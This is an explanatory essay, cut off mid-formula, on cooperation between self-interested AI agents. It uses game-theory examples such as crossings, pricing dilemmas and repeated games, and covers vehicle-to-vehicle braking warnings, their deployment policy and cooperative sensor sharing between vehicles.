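# Cooperation between self-interested AI systems in driving and in trading

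## Shared, mixed and opposed interests

A self-driving car acts for its passengers or for the company that runs the fleet, and a program that sets a shop's prices or trades shares also acts for somebody. When two such systems meet at a junction or in a market, how well each one does depends partly on what the other does, and the people they act for may want different things. Researchers who study cooperation between self-interested AI systems ask when such systems do better by sharing information and restraining themselves, and who gains when they do.

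The agent is the machine system that chooses the actions, and its owner is the person or firm it acts for. Economists call the owner the principal, as does *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents deal with each other. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. "Self-interested" means only that the agent's choices follow its owner's payoff, not that the machine is greedy or has feelings.

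Engineers can write an agent's rules by hand, but many agents learn them by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward over time. Its builders decide what the reward measures. The reward may reflect the owner's payoff well or badly, and the builders may also include other people's payoffs. Including them is one way to give an agent a cooperative disposition (a tendency to cooperate when it could do otherwise). If the builders leave out a pedestrian's delay or a customer's bill, that delay or bill affects what the agent learns only if it happens to change a later reward.

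*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the name "cooperative AI" for research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper distinguishes this from AI alignment, which tries to make a machine's goals match what its owner intends. Cooperative AI takes the goals as given and considers several owners whose wishes all count. For example, even if every car serves its own passengers perfectly, the cars can still end up in a traffic jam.

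Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a lane change. Car A is trying to cross several lanes of dense traffic, and car B would make room if A were certain to keep moving and not settle in B's lane. For this to work, B has to understand what A is trying to do, and A has to communicate it and make a commitment that B can rely on. Dafoe and colleagues add institutions to these abilities, which are rules and conventions that shape everyone's behaviour, such as a charge for driving at busy hours.

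How hard it is to cooperate depends on how much the parties' interests overlap. The three tables use invented numbers to show shared, mixed and opposed interests. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the party named on the left.

### A blind crossing

Two vehicles approach a crossing where a building hides each from the other. If both go, they crash and each loses 100. If one goes first, it gets 2 and the other, which crosses a moment later, gets 1. If both wait, neither gets anything.

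| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The standard tool for analyzing such a table is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose A goes and B waits. A would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and B would drop from 1 to −100 by going, so this is an equilibrium. The same holds with the roles reversed. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, since either vehicle could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by going.

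So there are two good outcomes, and the difficulty is that both vehicles have to pick the same one. There is a third equilibrium, in which each vehicle chooses at random. If B goes with probability q, A gets 2 − 102q on average by going and q by waiting. These are equal when q is 2/103, or just under 2%. If both vehicles go with this probability, they both wait about 96% of the time, crash about once in 2,650 meetings, and get about 0.02 each on average. If a traffic light let each go first half the time, they would average 1.5 each.

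Going first rather than second is worth 1 to each vehicle, while avoiding a crash is worth more than 100. Each vehicle therefore gains when the other knows it is coming, which is why collision warnings can work even between vehicles that have not interacted before. If the payoffs of 2 and 1 were both 1.5, the vehicles would have no conflict over who goes first. The game would then be one of pure common interest, in which whatever is better for one party is better for the other. Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on the same road as close enough to this case, because a collision would harm both far more than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

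A shared goal does not determine which equilibrium agents will play, so agents that have learned different conventions can still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers created the conflict deliberately and used a model that was already old by 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how often real vehicles would fail.

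### Two sellers

Two shops sell the same product, and each can price high or low. If both price high, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it takes the customers and earns 5 while the other earns 0. If both price low, each earns 1.

| | Y prices high | Y prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **X prices high** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X prices low** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Y prices high, X earns 5 by pricing low and 3 by pricing high. If Y prices low, X earns 1 by pricing low and nothing by pricing high. Pricing low is better for X whatever Y does, and the same goes for Y. In the only Nash equilibrium, both price low and each earns 1, although each would earn 3 if both priced high.

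This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when the payoff for defecting alone (here 5) is higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), which is higher than for mutual defection (1), which is higher than for cooperating alone (0). The mathematician John Nash gave an example with the same order in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), an early article on the equilibrium now named after him. He also proved there that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random. The proof does not guarantee that the equilibrium is good for any player.

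*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing large groups of AI agents, expresses the gap as a formula using W, the sum of the players' payoffs. Among the sellers, W is 6 when both price high but 2 at the equilibrium, because either can earn an extra 2 by undercutting the other. The paper describes this gap as a systematic feature of games in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. That seems too strong, because the vehicles' interests at the crossing also partly conflict, yet whenever one goes and the other waits, the total is 3, the highest in the table, and neither can gain by deviating.

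A bigger problem with W is that it counts only the players. The table leaves out the sellers' customers, who pay more when the sellers' payoffs rise from 1 each to 3 each. The sellers' dilemma helps customers because it keeps prices down.

### A hidden coin

One agent hides a coin under a cup, heads up or tails up, and another bets on which side is up. The loser pays the winner 1 unit.

| | Coin is heads | Coin is tails |
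|---|---|---|
| **Guesses heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Guesses tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. One party's gain is the other's loss, so no promise or exchange of messages can leave both better off. No cell is an equilibrium, because the loser would have done better by choosing differently. In the only equilibrium, both parties choose at random with even odds, and each earns 0 on average.

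Information has a very different effect here than at the crossing. If the guesser gets a hint that is right three times in four, it wins 0.5 per round on average and the hider loses 0.5. Revealing where the coin is can only hurt the hider, and the guesser knows this, so it has no reason to believe anything the hider tells it.

### Why most conflicts are mixed

Games in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict are called mixed-motive games. Suppose a seller's agent would sell a machine for any price above 100 and a buyer's agent would pay up to 140. Each unit added to the price moves from buyer to seller, so the choice of price is zero-sum, but both agents benefit from reaching a deal, and if they fail to, they lose 40 between them. The sellers' table is also a mixed-motive game and, strictly speaking, so is the crossing. People often describe two parties as having "opposing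 payoffs" when they mean only that the parties disagree about something.

Players' interests are rarely completely opposed. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two choices each can face when payoffs are only ranked. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Pure opposition is even rarer with a third player, because some pair can usually gain by working together, if only against the other player. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of systems in which several language models interact, also classifies most realistic settings as mixed.

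AI research has not always focused on mixed interests. The famous successes of game-playing AI, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came in zero-sum games, which are mathematically much easier than mixed-motive games. When Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword, they found that roughly 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations on multi-agent topics were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Keyword sorting is crude, but the difference is large. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of training environments for mixed-motive games, still describes these games as less systematically covered than purely cooperative and purely competitive ones.

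*EnactToM* (2026) tests agents that move between rooms, handle objects and send each other a limited number of messages. When all the agents share a goal, they mostly fail because a useful fact never reaches the partner who needs it. When their motives are mixed, an agent also has to decide whether to share the fact, and some agents revealed their private aims so early that their partners could block them.

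### Meeting again

Two shops on the same street, X and Y, reset their prices every week, and each can see what the other charged the week before. Let p be the probability that there will be another round after the current one, and suppose Y prices high until X undercuts it, then prices low forever. If X keeps its price high, its expected total is 3/(1 − p). If it undercuts now, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when p is one half or more.

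The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) calls the probability p that two players will meet again "the shadow of the future". For pricing programs that meet the same rival every hour, p is very close to 1, which is partly why economists worry that they will learn to keep prices high. Two cars at a crossing will probably never meet again, so neither can reward or punish the other later. They also have less need to, because once it is clear who goes first, neither gains by breaking the arrangement.

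In theory, the argument fails if both sellers know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both price low. Both can foresee this, so they also price low in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People mostly don't behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no known end, except in the last few rounds.

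Tit-for-tat is a gentler rule than punishing for ever. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other side did last. It won two well-known computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. With the sellers' numbers, it needs a higher p than permanent punishment does, at least two thirds, because X could undercut once and then return to high prices after a single round at 0. X would earn 5 and then 0 that way, compared with 3 in each round from keeping prices high.

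A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other after any history, including one with a mistake in it. Dafoe and colleagues give tit-for-tat as an example, but the encyclopedia correctly states that it is not one. If one of two tit-for-tat sellers cuts its price once by mistake, they take turns undercutting each other from then on. When p is above two thirds, the seller whose turn it is to retaliate would do better not to. Tit-for-tat also came only fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament modelled closely on Axelrod's.

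Repetition makes cooperation on high prices possible but not certain. Pricing low in every round remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts. The folk theorem implies that for any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which both sellers price high in that fraction. Which equilibrium the sellers reach depends on their history and on how they learn.

### Whose gain counts

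In game theory, "cooperate" is only the name of a move. The move can help some people and harm others, including people who are not players in the game. Hammond and colleagues use the term collusion for cooperation that should not have happened. They distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from conflict, in which agents with different goals miss a result that would have been better for someone and worse for nobody.

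Responsible behaviour is judged by its effects on three parties: the owner, the counterpart (the party on the other side of the dealing) and third parties (anyone else the dealing affects). At the crossing, taking turns is good for both vehicles and for any pedestrian a crash might have hurt. High prices are good for both sellers and bad for their customers. A seller that undercuts its rival helps its owner and the customers but hurts the rival, and most people want markets to work this way. Under this test, an arrangement is not good merely because it suits the agents in it. The test does not settle how much weight each party's interest should get, and people will disagree about that.

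Tests of cooperation can miss harm to people outside the cooperating group. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) places language-model agents in simulated social situations where they can reach their own goals only by finding mutual gains, and scores them by the share of agents in the group that play jointly cooperative strategies. This is a sensible measure of whether an agent can cooperate, but two sellers who cooperate to keep prices high would score very well unless the group also included their customers.

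Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge the danger but hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate will do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while improved skill at threatening others tends to cancel out when everyone has it. The hypothesis is most convincing where nearly everyone affected can take part, which shoppers usually cannot do when two pricing programs settle on a price.

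## How vehicles warn each other in time to brake

A rear-end collision is bad for both cars, so a driver who brakes hard wants the driver behind to know as early as possible. Their interests align about as closely as those of the two vehicles at the blind crossing. Brake lights already warn the car directly behind. Radio can also reach cars further back, and it works around corners and in fog.

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or other road users. Communication between vehicles is called vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V). Safety warnings travel directly between radios rather than through a phone mast.

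### One warning from start to finish

A car with V2X sends status messages continually, even when nothing is wrong. Each message gives the car's position, speed and heading, and can include its acceleration and whether it is braking. The European standard version is the Cooperative Awareness Message, and the American one is the Basic Safety Message. According to *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues, 2025), cars send between one and ten status messages a second, depending on how much their movement is changing and how busy the radio channel is.

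A vehicle sends an event message only when something happens, such as an emergency stop, to report what happened and where. The European version is the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message. The vehicle can send it without waiting for its next status message. A car at 130 km/h travels 36 m in a second, so a following car that relied on status messages sent at their slowest rate could learn of the braking too late.

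*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) gives the time taken by each step between one car braking and the driver behind responding. The front car brakes at 9 m/s², which is close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. Its equipment takes 10 milliseconds to generate the event message, and the radio takes up to 100 milliseconds more to deliver it. An alert then appears in the car behind, and its driver brakes 0.75 seconds later. A driver without an alert takes 2.5 seconds to notice the braking and respond.

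At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, those 1.75 seconds are worth 63 m. The system delays use up at most 4 m of that.

Whether 63 m is enough depends on the gap between the cars. Both cars have the same braking distance, v²/2a = 36.1²/18, or about 72 m, so the car behind avoids a collision if the gap is longer than the distance it covers before braking. That distance is 90 m without a warning and at most 31 m with one. With a gap of 60 m, an unwarned driver hits the front car at about 84 km/h, when the front car has almost stopped, while a warned driver stops with at least 29 m to spare.

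The reaction times come from an American road-design manual, and the 2.5-second figure is set high to allow for slow drivers. An attentive driver who would have reacted in 1.5 seconds anyway saves only 27 m.

Many cars also have driver assistance systems that detect the vehicle in front with cameras and radar. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assume that these systems take 100 milliseconds to detect the braking and then alert the driver, who again reacts in 0.75 seconds. So when two cars have a clear view of each other, radio is hardly any faster than a good sensor. On a straight road, its advantage comes from warnings sent by cars further ahead.

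### Delays along a line of cars

Suppose cars A, B and C are driving in a line without any warning equipment, and A brakes hard. B's driver starts braking 2.5 seconds later. C's driver can't see past B, so C starts braking 2.5 seconds after B, or 5 seconds after A. By then A has been stationary for a second. A fourth car would start braking 7.5 seconds after A.

Sensors in C shorten only C's own part of the delay, because B blocks their view of A too. An event message from A removes B's part as well. The table assumes that the cars are 60 m apart and that B, which has no equipment, hits A and stops at the point of impact.

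| C's equipment | C starts braking after | Distance C covers first | C's speed on reaching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 s | 181 m | 119 km/h |
| Driver assistance | 3.35 s | 121 m | 15 km/h |
| V2X, with V2X also in A | up to 0.86 s | up to 31 m | C stops nearly 90 m short |

A needs a radio for this to work, but B doesn't. C's early braking also helps whoever is behind C, even if they never bought the system. A fourth driver with no equipment sees C's brake lights within a second and reacts after about 3.4 seconds instead of 7.5.

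### What happened in the simulation

Lucas-Estañ and colleagues, from a Spanish university and Toyota, tested these rules in a traffic simulator. The simulated motorway was 5 km long and had two lanes in each direction, with 60 vehicles per kilometre travelling at an average of 130 km/h. They made vehicles brake suddenly and counted the direct and chain collisions that followed. The radio model included lost messages, for example when other vehicles blocked the signal or two transmissions clashed.

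They then varied the penetration rate, which is the share of vehicles that carry a technology. Collisions fell by half when 45% of vehicles had both V2X and driver assistance. The same reduction required about 55% of vehicles with V2X alone, or about 66% with driver assistance alone.

Driver assistance also reduced the share of collisions that were severe, which the researchers defined as a speed difference of more than 30 m/s (108 km/h) between the two vehicles. Adding V2X cut the number of collisions and either kept the severe share the same or reduced it further.

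These results apply to human drivers who receive warnings. No car in the simulation brakes by itself, although many real driver assistance systems do. Every driver who gets an alert believes it and acts in 0.75 seconds, and no one learns to ignore the display after false alarms. The warnings would probably help less in lighter traffic. If the 60 vehicles are spread over all four lanes, they are about 67 m apart in each lane, which is too close for an unwarned driver at this speed but comfortable for a warned one.

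### Why early buyers gain little

A V2V warning works only if both vehicles have a radio. If a share p of vehicles have one, and they are spread randomly through traffic, the chance that both vehicles in a pair have it is p². With 10% of vehicles equipped, only 1% of pairs can exchange a warning. With 30% it is 9%, with 50% it is 25%, and with 90% it is 81%. A camera works regardless of what equipment the car in front has, so the benefit of camera-based driver assistance grows roughly in proportion to the share of vehicles that have it.

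The chance that the car ahead can send a warning is p, the share of cars with the radio. The first buyer therefore gets no warnings, and someone who buys when p is 30% can get them from about three cars in ten. Each purchase also helps owners who already have the radio, but the buyer isn't paid for that, which is one reason owners may be unwilling to equip their cars. Cost may also deter them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) puts the hardware for one vehicle at $600 to $2,800 in American projects, before installation and testing.

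The square law is only approximate. In the simulation, V2X overtakes driver assistance once penetration is above about 20%. This could not happen if only direct pairs mattered and each alert were equally useful, because p² is always smaller than p. At 55% penetration, V2X halves collisions, although only 30% of direct pairs have a radio at both ends. Chains of cars probably explain the difference. A car with V2X can receive a warning from any of several cars ahead, and by braking early it protects cars behind it.

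Driver assistance is reaching vehicles sooner than V2X. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues cite reports that more than 30% of the world's vehicles already have driver assistance, while V2X is only beginning to spread. When they simulated this uneven rollout, V2X added some benefit even when few vehicles had it, but the gains became significant only when about 20–30% of vehicles did.

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication could take a long time to become widespread. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) counts more than 284 million vehicles on American roads and notes that new technology spreads slowly as they are replaced. The department's *Mathematical Models Forecast Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Enhanced Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) summarises a model that assumes every vehicle already has driver assistance. It forecasts that V2X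 and driver assistance together would address 88% of crashes between vehicles 15 years after V2X goes into mass production, and 98% after 30 years, though addressing a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it.

### When the car brakes by itself

Automatic braking removes the driver's reaction time, but engineers have to decide how far a car should rely on a radio message, because full emergency braking at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Current safety rules require the information that triggers full braking to meet a certified level of reliability, and standard V2X messages don't. They could be wrong by accident or, as a later section discusses, on purpose.

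Zimmermann and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch propose braking in two stages. A V2X message may trigger partial braking at 4 m/s², but only the car's own sensors may trigger full braking at 9 m/s². To avoid braking unnecessarily, the system waits until the predicted crash is no farther away than the distance the car needs to stop. It also can't start braking earlier than a set time before the crash, and the researchers tried limits of 2, 1.5 and 1.25 seconds.

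The limit matters because partial braking takes longer to stop a car than full braking. With the researchers' formula, which allows for the delay before the brakes act, a car at 50 km/h needs about 26 m to stop with partial braking and 14 m with full braking. At a steady 50 km/h, it would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.0 seconds. Partial braking can therefore prevent a crash on its own if it can start 2 seconds beforehand, but if it has to wait until 1.25 seconds beforehand, it can only slow the car until the car's sensors detect the danger.

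The researchers first simulated 4,175 cases across 35 layouts of crossings where a building or a row of parked cars hides a car or bicycle coming from the side. In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025), the Bosch team replayed 925 crashes from a German accident database and calculated what each system would have done. The ranges below cover different sensors and time limits.

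| System | Crashes avoided, simulated crossings | Crashes avoided, recorded crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking, own sensors only | 39–64% | 34–39% |
| Partial braking, V2X only | not reported | 41–74% |
| Two-stage braking | 87–100% | 75–88% |

The recorded crashes are the better test, because real drivers steer and accelerate in ways that the simulated ones did not. Detecting vehicles around corners does not explain the whole improvement, however. With one radar and one camera, the sensor-only system failed because it detected the other vehicle too late in only 12.6% of the cases. In 27.7%, it failed because the road was slippery and the system did not account for the longer stopping distance. In another 14.5%, it held off braking because the driver could still have steered away.

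When the researchers gave the sensor-only system data on how slippery the road was and let it brake earlier, it avoided 62% of the crashes instead of 36%. When V2X partial braking had the same 1.25-second limit as the sensors, it avoided 41%, only slightly more than the ordinary sensor system. Much of the advantage of V2X in this study therefore comes from braking earlier.

Earlier braking is more likely to be unnecessary, because the longer the time before a predicted crash, the more likely it is that somebody would have turned or slowed down and avoided the crash anyway. Unnecessary braking could endanger the car behind, and neither study counts how often it would happen.

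Both studies also assume that every vehicle, including the bicycles, has a radio and that messages always arrive within 56 m. If 30% of vehicles had radios, only about 9% of these pairs could have exchanged messages. Roadside sensors could partly fill the gap by reporting vehicles that have no radio. The 925 recorded cases represent about 9,600 crashes a year, or 3% of German crashes that injure someone, so 88% of them is a small share of all such crashes.

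Cyclists have the most to gain. From the injury records, Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that a cyclist hit by a car has a more than 20% chance of severe or fatal injury at 20 km/h and an almost 80% chance at 60 km/h. In the simulated crossings with bicycles, partial braking from 1.5 seconds before the expected crash prevented every collision. But this requires a transmitter on the bicycle or another way to report the bicycle's presence.

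### Official forecasts and field results

The best-known official forecast is a 2017 estimate by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, of the effect of two V2V warnings. One warns drivers against entering a junction when another vehicle is coming from the side, and the other warns them against turning left across an oncoming vehicle. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) repeats the estimate that, when fully implemented, the two warnings could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes a year (13–18% of reported crashes) and save 987 to 1,366 lives.

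The forecast number of lives saved is much smaller than the forecast number of crashes prevented. It equals about 3–4% of the 36,640 people who, by the department's estimate, died in American motor vehicle crashes in 2025. The forecasts also assume that the technology is "fully implemented", which is a demanding condition. By the square law, if half of all vehicles had the radio, only a quarter of the pairs could use it. NHTSA based the forecasts on Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC), a radio technology that American regulators have since decided to phase out.

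Field trials have produced smaller and more varied results, and most measured driving behaviour instead of crashes. The closest test of V2V warnings in the department's 2024 briefing took place in Tampa, Florida, where the rate of forward-collision conflicts fell by 9%. A conflict is a near miss or a situation that could have become a crash. The Tampa project also estimated that warnings prevented 21 potential pedestrian crashes, but an estimate of crashes that didn't happen depends heavily on its assumptions.

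When 24 buses in Cleveland received alerts about pedestrians at three junctions with roadside equipment, their drivers' reaction time fell from 1.6 to 1.3 seconds. That saving of 0.3 seconds is far smaller than the 1.75 seconds that Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assume for motorway drivers. Professional bus drivers approaching a crossing are probably more alert than a tired motorway driver, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the measured one is a reason to be cautious about the assumed one. The department's table lists the Cleveland result in the same row as a Californian simulation in which communication prevented 97% of crashes between turning vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists.

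Other pilots tested messages from the road operator. In Wyoming, about 320 trucks, patrol vehicles and snowploughs received weather and road alerts on a motorway with severe winters. The share of vehicles travelling within 10 mph of the speed limit rose from 58.9% to 66.4%. More than half of the drivers slowed down after a winter weather alert, though some would surely have slowed down for the snow anyway. In Columbus, Ohio, drivers who received alerts kept to the limit in school zones 56% of the time, up from 18%. Salt Lake City reported a larger fall in crash rates on routes where snowploughs could request green lights, but this is not evidence about braking warnings.

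The trials provide little evidence on V2V because a few hundred equipped vehicles in a region rarely meet each other, and crashes are uncommon. The field results neither confirm nor refute NHTSA's forecast, which is about a fleet that doesn't exist yet.

### From a proposed mandate to voluntary use

A mandate avoids the problem of early buyers by making everyone buy at the same time. On 12 January 2017, NHTSA proposed to require V2V radios in all new light vehicles. The radios would have used DSRC or another technology able to communicate with it. NHTSA received 492 comments. Most of the organisations that commented broadly supported a mandate, while most of the individuals were worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

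In November 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American airwaves, reassigned 45 of the 75 MHz reserved for vehicles to unlicensed uses. It also required vehicle communication in the remaining 30 MHz to move from DSRC to C-V2X, a newer technology derived from mobile phone networks. NHTSA had based its technical requirements and forecast of benefits on DSRC. On 20 November 2023, NHTSA withdrew the proposal. It explained in the Federal Register (2023) that it still saw "tremendous promise" in the technology but would need significant analysis to decide whether a V2V standard was appropriate at all.

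In August 2024 the Department of Transportation published a national deployment plan with goals up to 2036, by which time it hoped to have V2X operating nationwide. The goals were not binding and came with no dedicated funding. The NTSB (2024), the federal crash investigator, has advocated the technology since 1995 and welcomed the plan as a first step. It still had ten open recommendations on V2X at the time.

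The U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a $60 million federally funded programme with trial sites in Texas, Utah and Arizona. The Texas and Utah teams demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026, including red-light warnings and alerts about pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The equipment worked with V2X units built in by vehicle manufacturers as well as with add-on units. In Texas the warnings kept working in rain so heavy that drivers could barely see the traffic lights. The demonstrations showed that the systems function, but they didn't measure crashes.

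National policy has moved away from relying on V2X. The department's road safety strategy of August 2026 promotes automatic emergency braking and doesn't mention V2X. The department also prefers to regulate how safely a vehicle performs rather than require particular hardware, which makes a new radio mandate less likely.

On 3 September 2026 the department followed this with a national strategy for automated vehicles. Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, a law-firm analysis, that the strategy is guidance and creates no new obligations. Automated vehicles should operate safely on existing roads without depending on V2X or smart infrastructure, and road operators are not expected to invest in equipment for them in the foreseeable future. It is sensible that safety should not depend on V2X while most vehicles have no radio. The strategy does not forbid V2X, but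 it leaves manufacturers to decide whether to install equipment that is of little use until their competitors install it too.

Other countries also allow the technology. Zimmermann and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Europe already had vehicles using the European counterpart of DSRC and that China had deployed the cellular version. India issued rules on 10 June 2026 that let vehicles use C-V2X units between 5,875 and 5,905 MHz without an individual licence. The units still need type approval and have no protection from interference, as the law firm Khaitan & Co explains on Mondaq. The rules do not require anyone to fit them.

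## How vehicles share what their sensors see

A status message or braking warning describes only the vehicle that sends it, and pedestrians rarely carry a suitable radio. Suppose a woman steps out in front of a delivery truck stopped at the kerb to cross the road. The truck hides her from the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) of a car coming up behind it, but a second car coming the other way can see her. If the second car sends her position to the first, the first can brake before she comes into view.

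In cooperative perception, vehicles send each other what their sensors detect, so each has information about objects its own sensors cannot detect. Roadside cameras and lidars can also contribute data.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators found that she had got out of the last of five queuing cars and crossed in front of it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before reaching her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

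If the taxi braked at 9 m/s², it needed at most another 0.4 m to stop, which it covered in about 0.05 seconds at its original speed. A camera on the front of the car she had just left would probably have seen her well before that. Even with a radio delay of 0.1 seconds, a message from that car could have prevented the collision.

### Three things to send

A vehicle can send raw sensor data, features that a neural network has extracted from the data, or a list of the objects it has detected. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls these early, intermediate and late fusion. The names refer to when the receiver combines the other vehicle's information with its own.

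When a vehicle shares raw data, the receiver adds the sender's images or laser points to its own and searches the combined data for objects. This can reveal a pedestrian whom neither vehicle would have recognised alone, for example if each had only a few laser points on her. The drawback is the amount of data. A lidar that records 100,000 points per sweep, at ten sweeps a second and 16 bytes per point, produces 128 megabits a second.

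Features are numbers that a neural network calculates for each patch of ground around the vehicle to describe what seems to be there. They take less space after compression and can preserve faint evidence of an object. But the receiver's network must be able to interpret them, which limits the benefits to vehicles that use the same learned representation, as Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopReflect*. To exchange features, two manufacturers would have to share a network or build a translator, and might have to do so again after each update.

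An object list gives the type, position, speed and size of each object. The European standard version is the Collective Perception Message, which any manufacturer can implement. An object list leaves out anything the sender's software failed to recognise.

| What is sent | Example data rate | What it can reveal | What the vehicles must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 128 Mbit/s | Objects neither vehicle recognised alone | Sensor formats and calibration |
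| Compressed features | 10 Mbit/s | Many of the same objects | Matching neural networks |
| Object list | 0.08 Mbit/s | Objects the sender recognised | A message standard |

The rates are illustrative. The feature example uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells with eight one-byte numbers per cell, and the list has 20 objects of 50 bytes each. Both vehicles send ten updates a second.

Liao and colleagues tested feature sharing with recordings from a junction near Munich, where a car received features from roadside cameras and a lidar. They scored detection out of 100, deducting points for missing objects and for reporting objects that weren't there. Sharing raised the score from 28.6 to 54.1 for a car with only a camera, and from 61.9 to 71.1 for a car with a camera and a lidar. These scores leave out objects completely hidden from the car, so they don't measure how well the system would find the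 woman in front of the truck.

### Late messages and wrong positions

A moving object changes position before a message about it reaches another vehicle. In 0.1 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m. In half a second, the car moves 7 m. If the message includes the object's speed and the time it was measured, the receiver can estimate where the object is now. The estimate will be wrong if the object has braked or turned since.

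Position errors are harder to correct. The sender measures where the pedestrian is relative to itself, so the receiver needs to know where both vehicles are and which way they are facing. An error of 1 m in the sender's estimate of its own position shifts everything it reports by 1 m. If its heading estimate is off by 1°, the reported position of a pedestrian 50 m away shifts sideways by almost 0.9 m, which could place her on the pavement instead of in the road. When both vehicles can see her, the receiver may treat her as two people.

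A car that overestimates its distance from an obstacle will brake too late, so Liao and colleagues scored the systems again, giving more weight to covering the side of the object nearest the car. For a car with only a lidar, the benefit of the roadside data fell from 10.5 points to 0.7. With a camera and a lidar, it was still 7.5. The shared data helped the car find objects but tended to place them slightly too far away.

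Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, simulated a roadside server that collects vehicles' status messages and object lists. For each vehicle, the server finds nearby objects that others have reported but that vehicle has not. It projects their movements up to 10 seconds ahead, assuming constant speed, and sends the vehicle only the objects that would come within 5 m of it.

In one test, two vehicles approached a merge with a building between them. The researchers recorded the lowest predicted time to closest approach during each encounter. At speeds from 40 to 120 km/h, the median was at most 0.08 seconds without the server and between 3.8 and 9.5 seconds with it. The vehicles also finished their trips sooner with the server, because they slowed gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment.

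When the server checked for hidden objects ten times a second, losing 80% of its messages made little difference, since about two a second still arrived. When it checked once a second, the same loss left one message every five seconds on average, and most of the benefit disappeared at 100–120 km/h. Vehicles in the simulation discard an object after about a second without an update. The simulation drops each message independently. Real losses often come in runs, for instance while a truck blocks the signal, and would probably reduce the benefit more at the same average rate.

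### How many vehicles need to share

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how much danger from hidden road users would remain when different fractions of vehicles share sensor data. They created a measure, the Risk of Tracking Loss (RTL), that combines how long a road user stays hidden with how dangerous the situation is.

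Take a cyclist, i, and a driver, j. While j can see i, the risk is zero. While j cannot, the risk at each moment is

P = min(1, k × Δv / d²)

where Δv is their relative speed in metres per second and d is the distance between them in metres. The factor k depends on the situation. When both are moving, its standard value is 3 or 1 if their possible positions over the next 0.6 seconds overlap, and 0.4 or 0.2 if they don't. Crossing paths get more weight than other conflicts because side impacts tend to injure people more severely.

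The researchers add up P over each unbroken period in which i is hidden from j. The RTL of i is the largest total for any such period and any other road user:

RTL(i) = max over j and hidden periods of ∫ P dt

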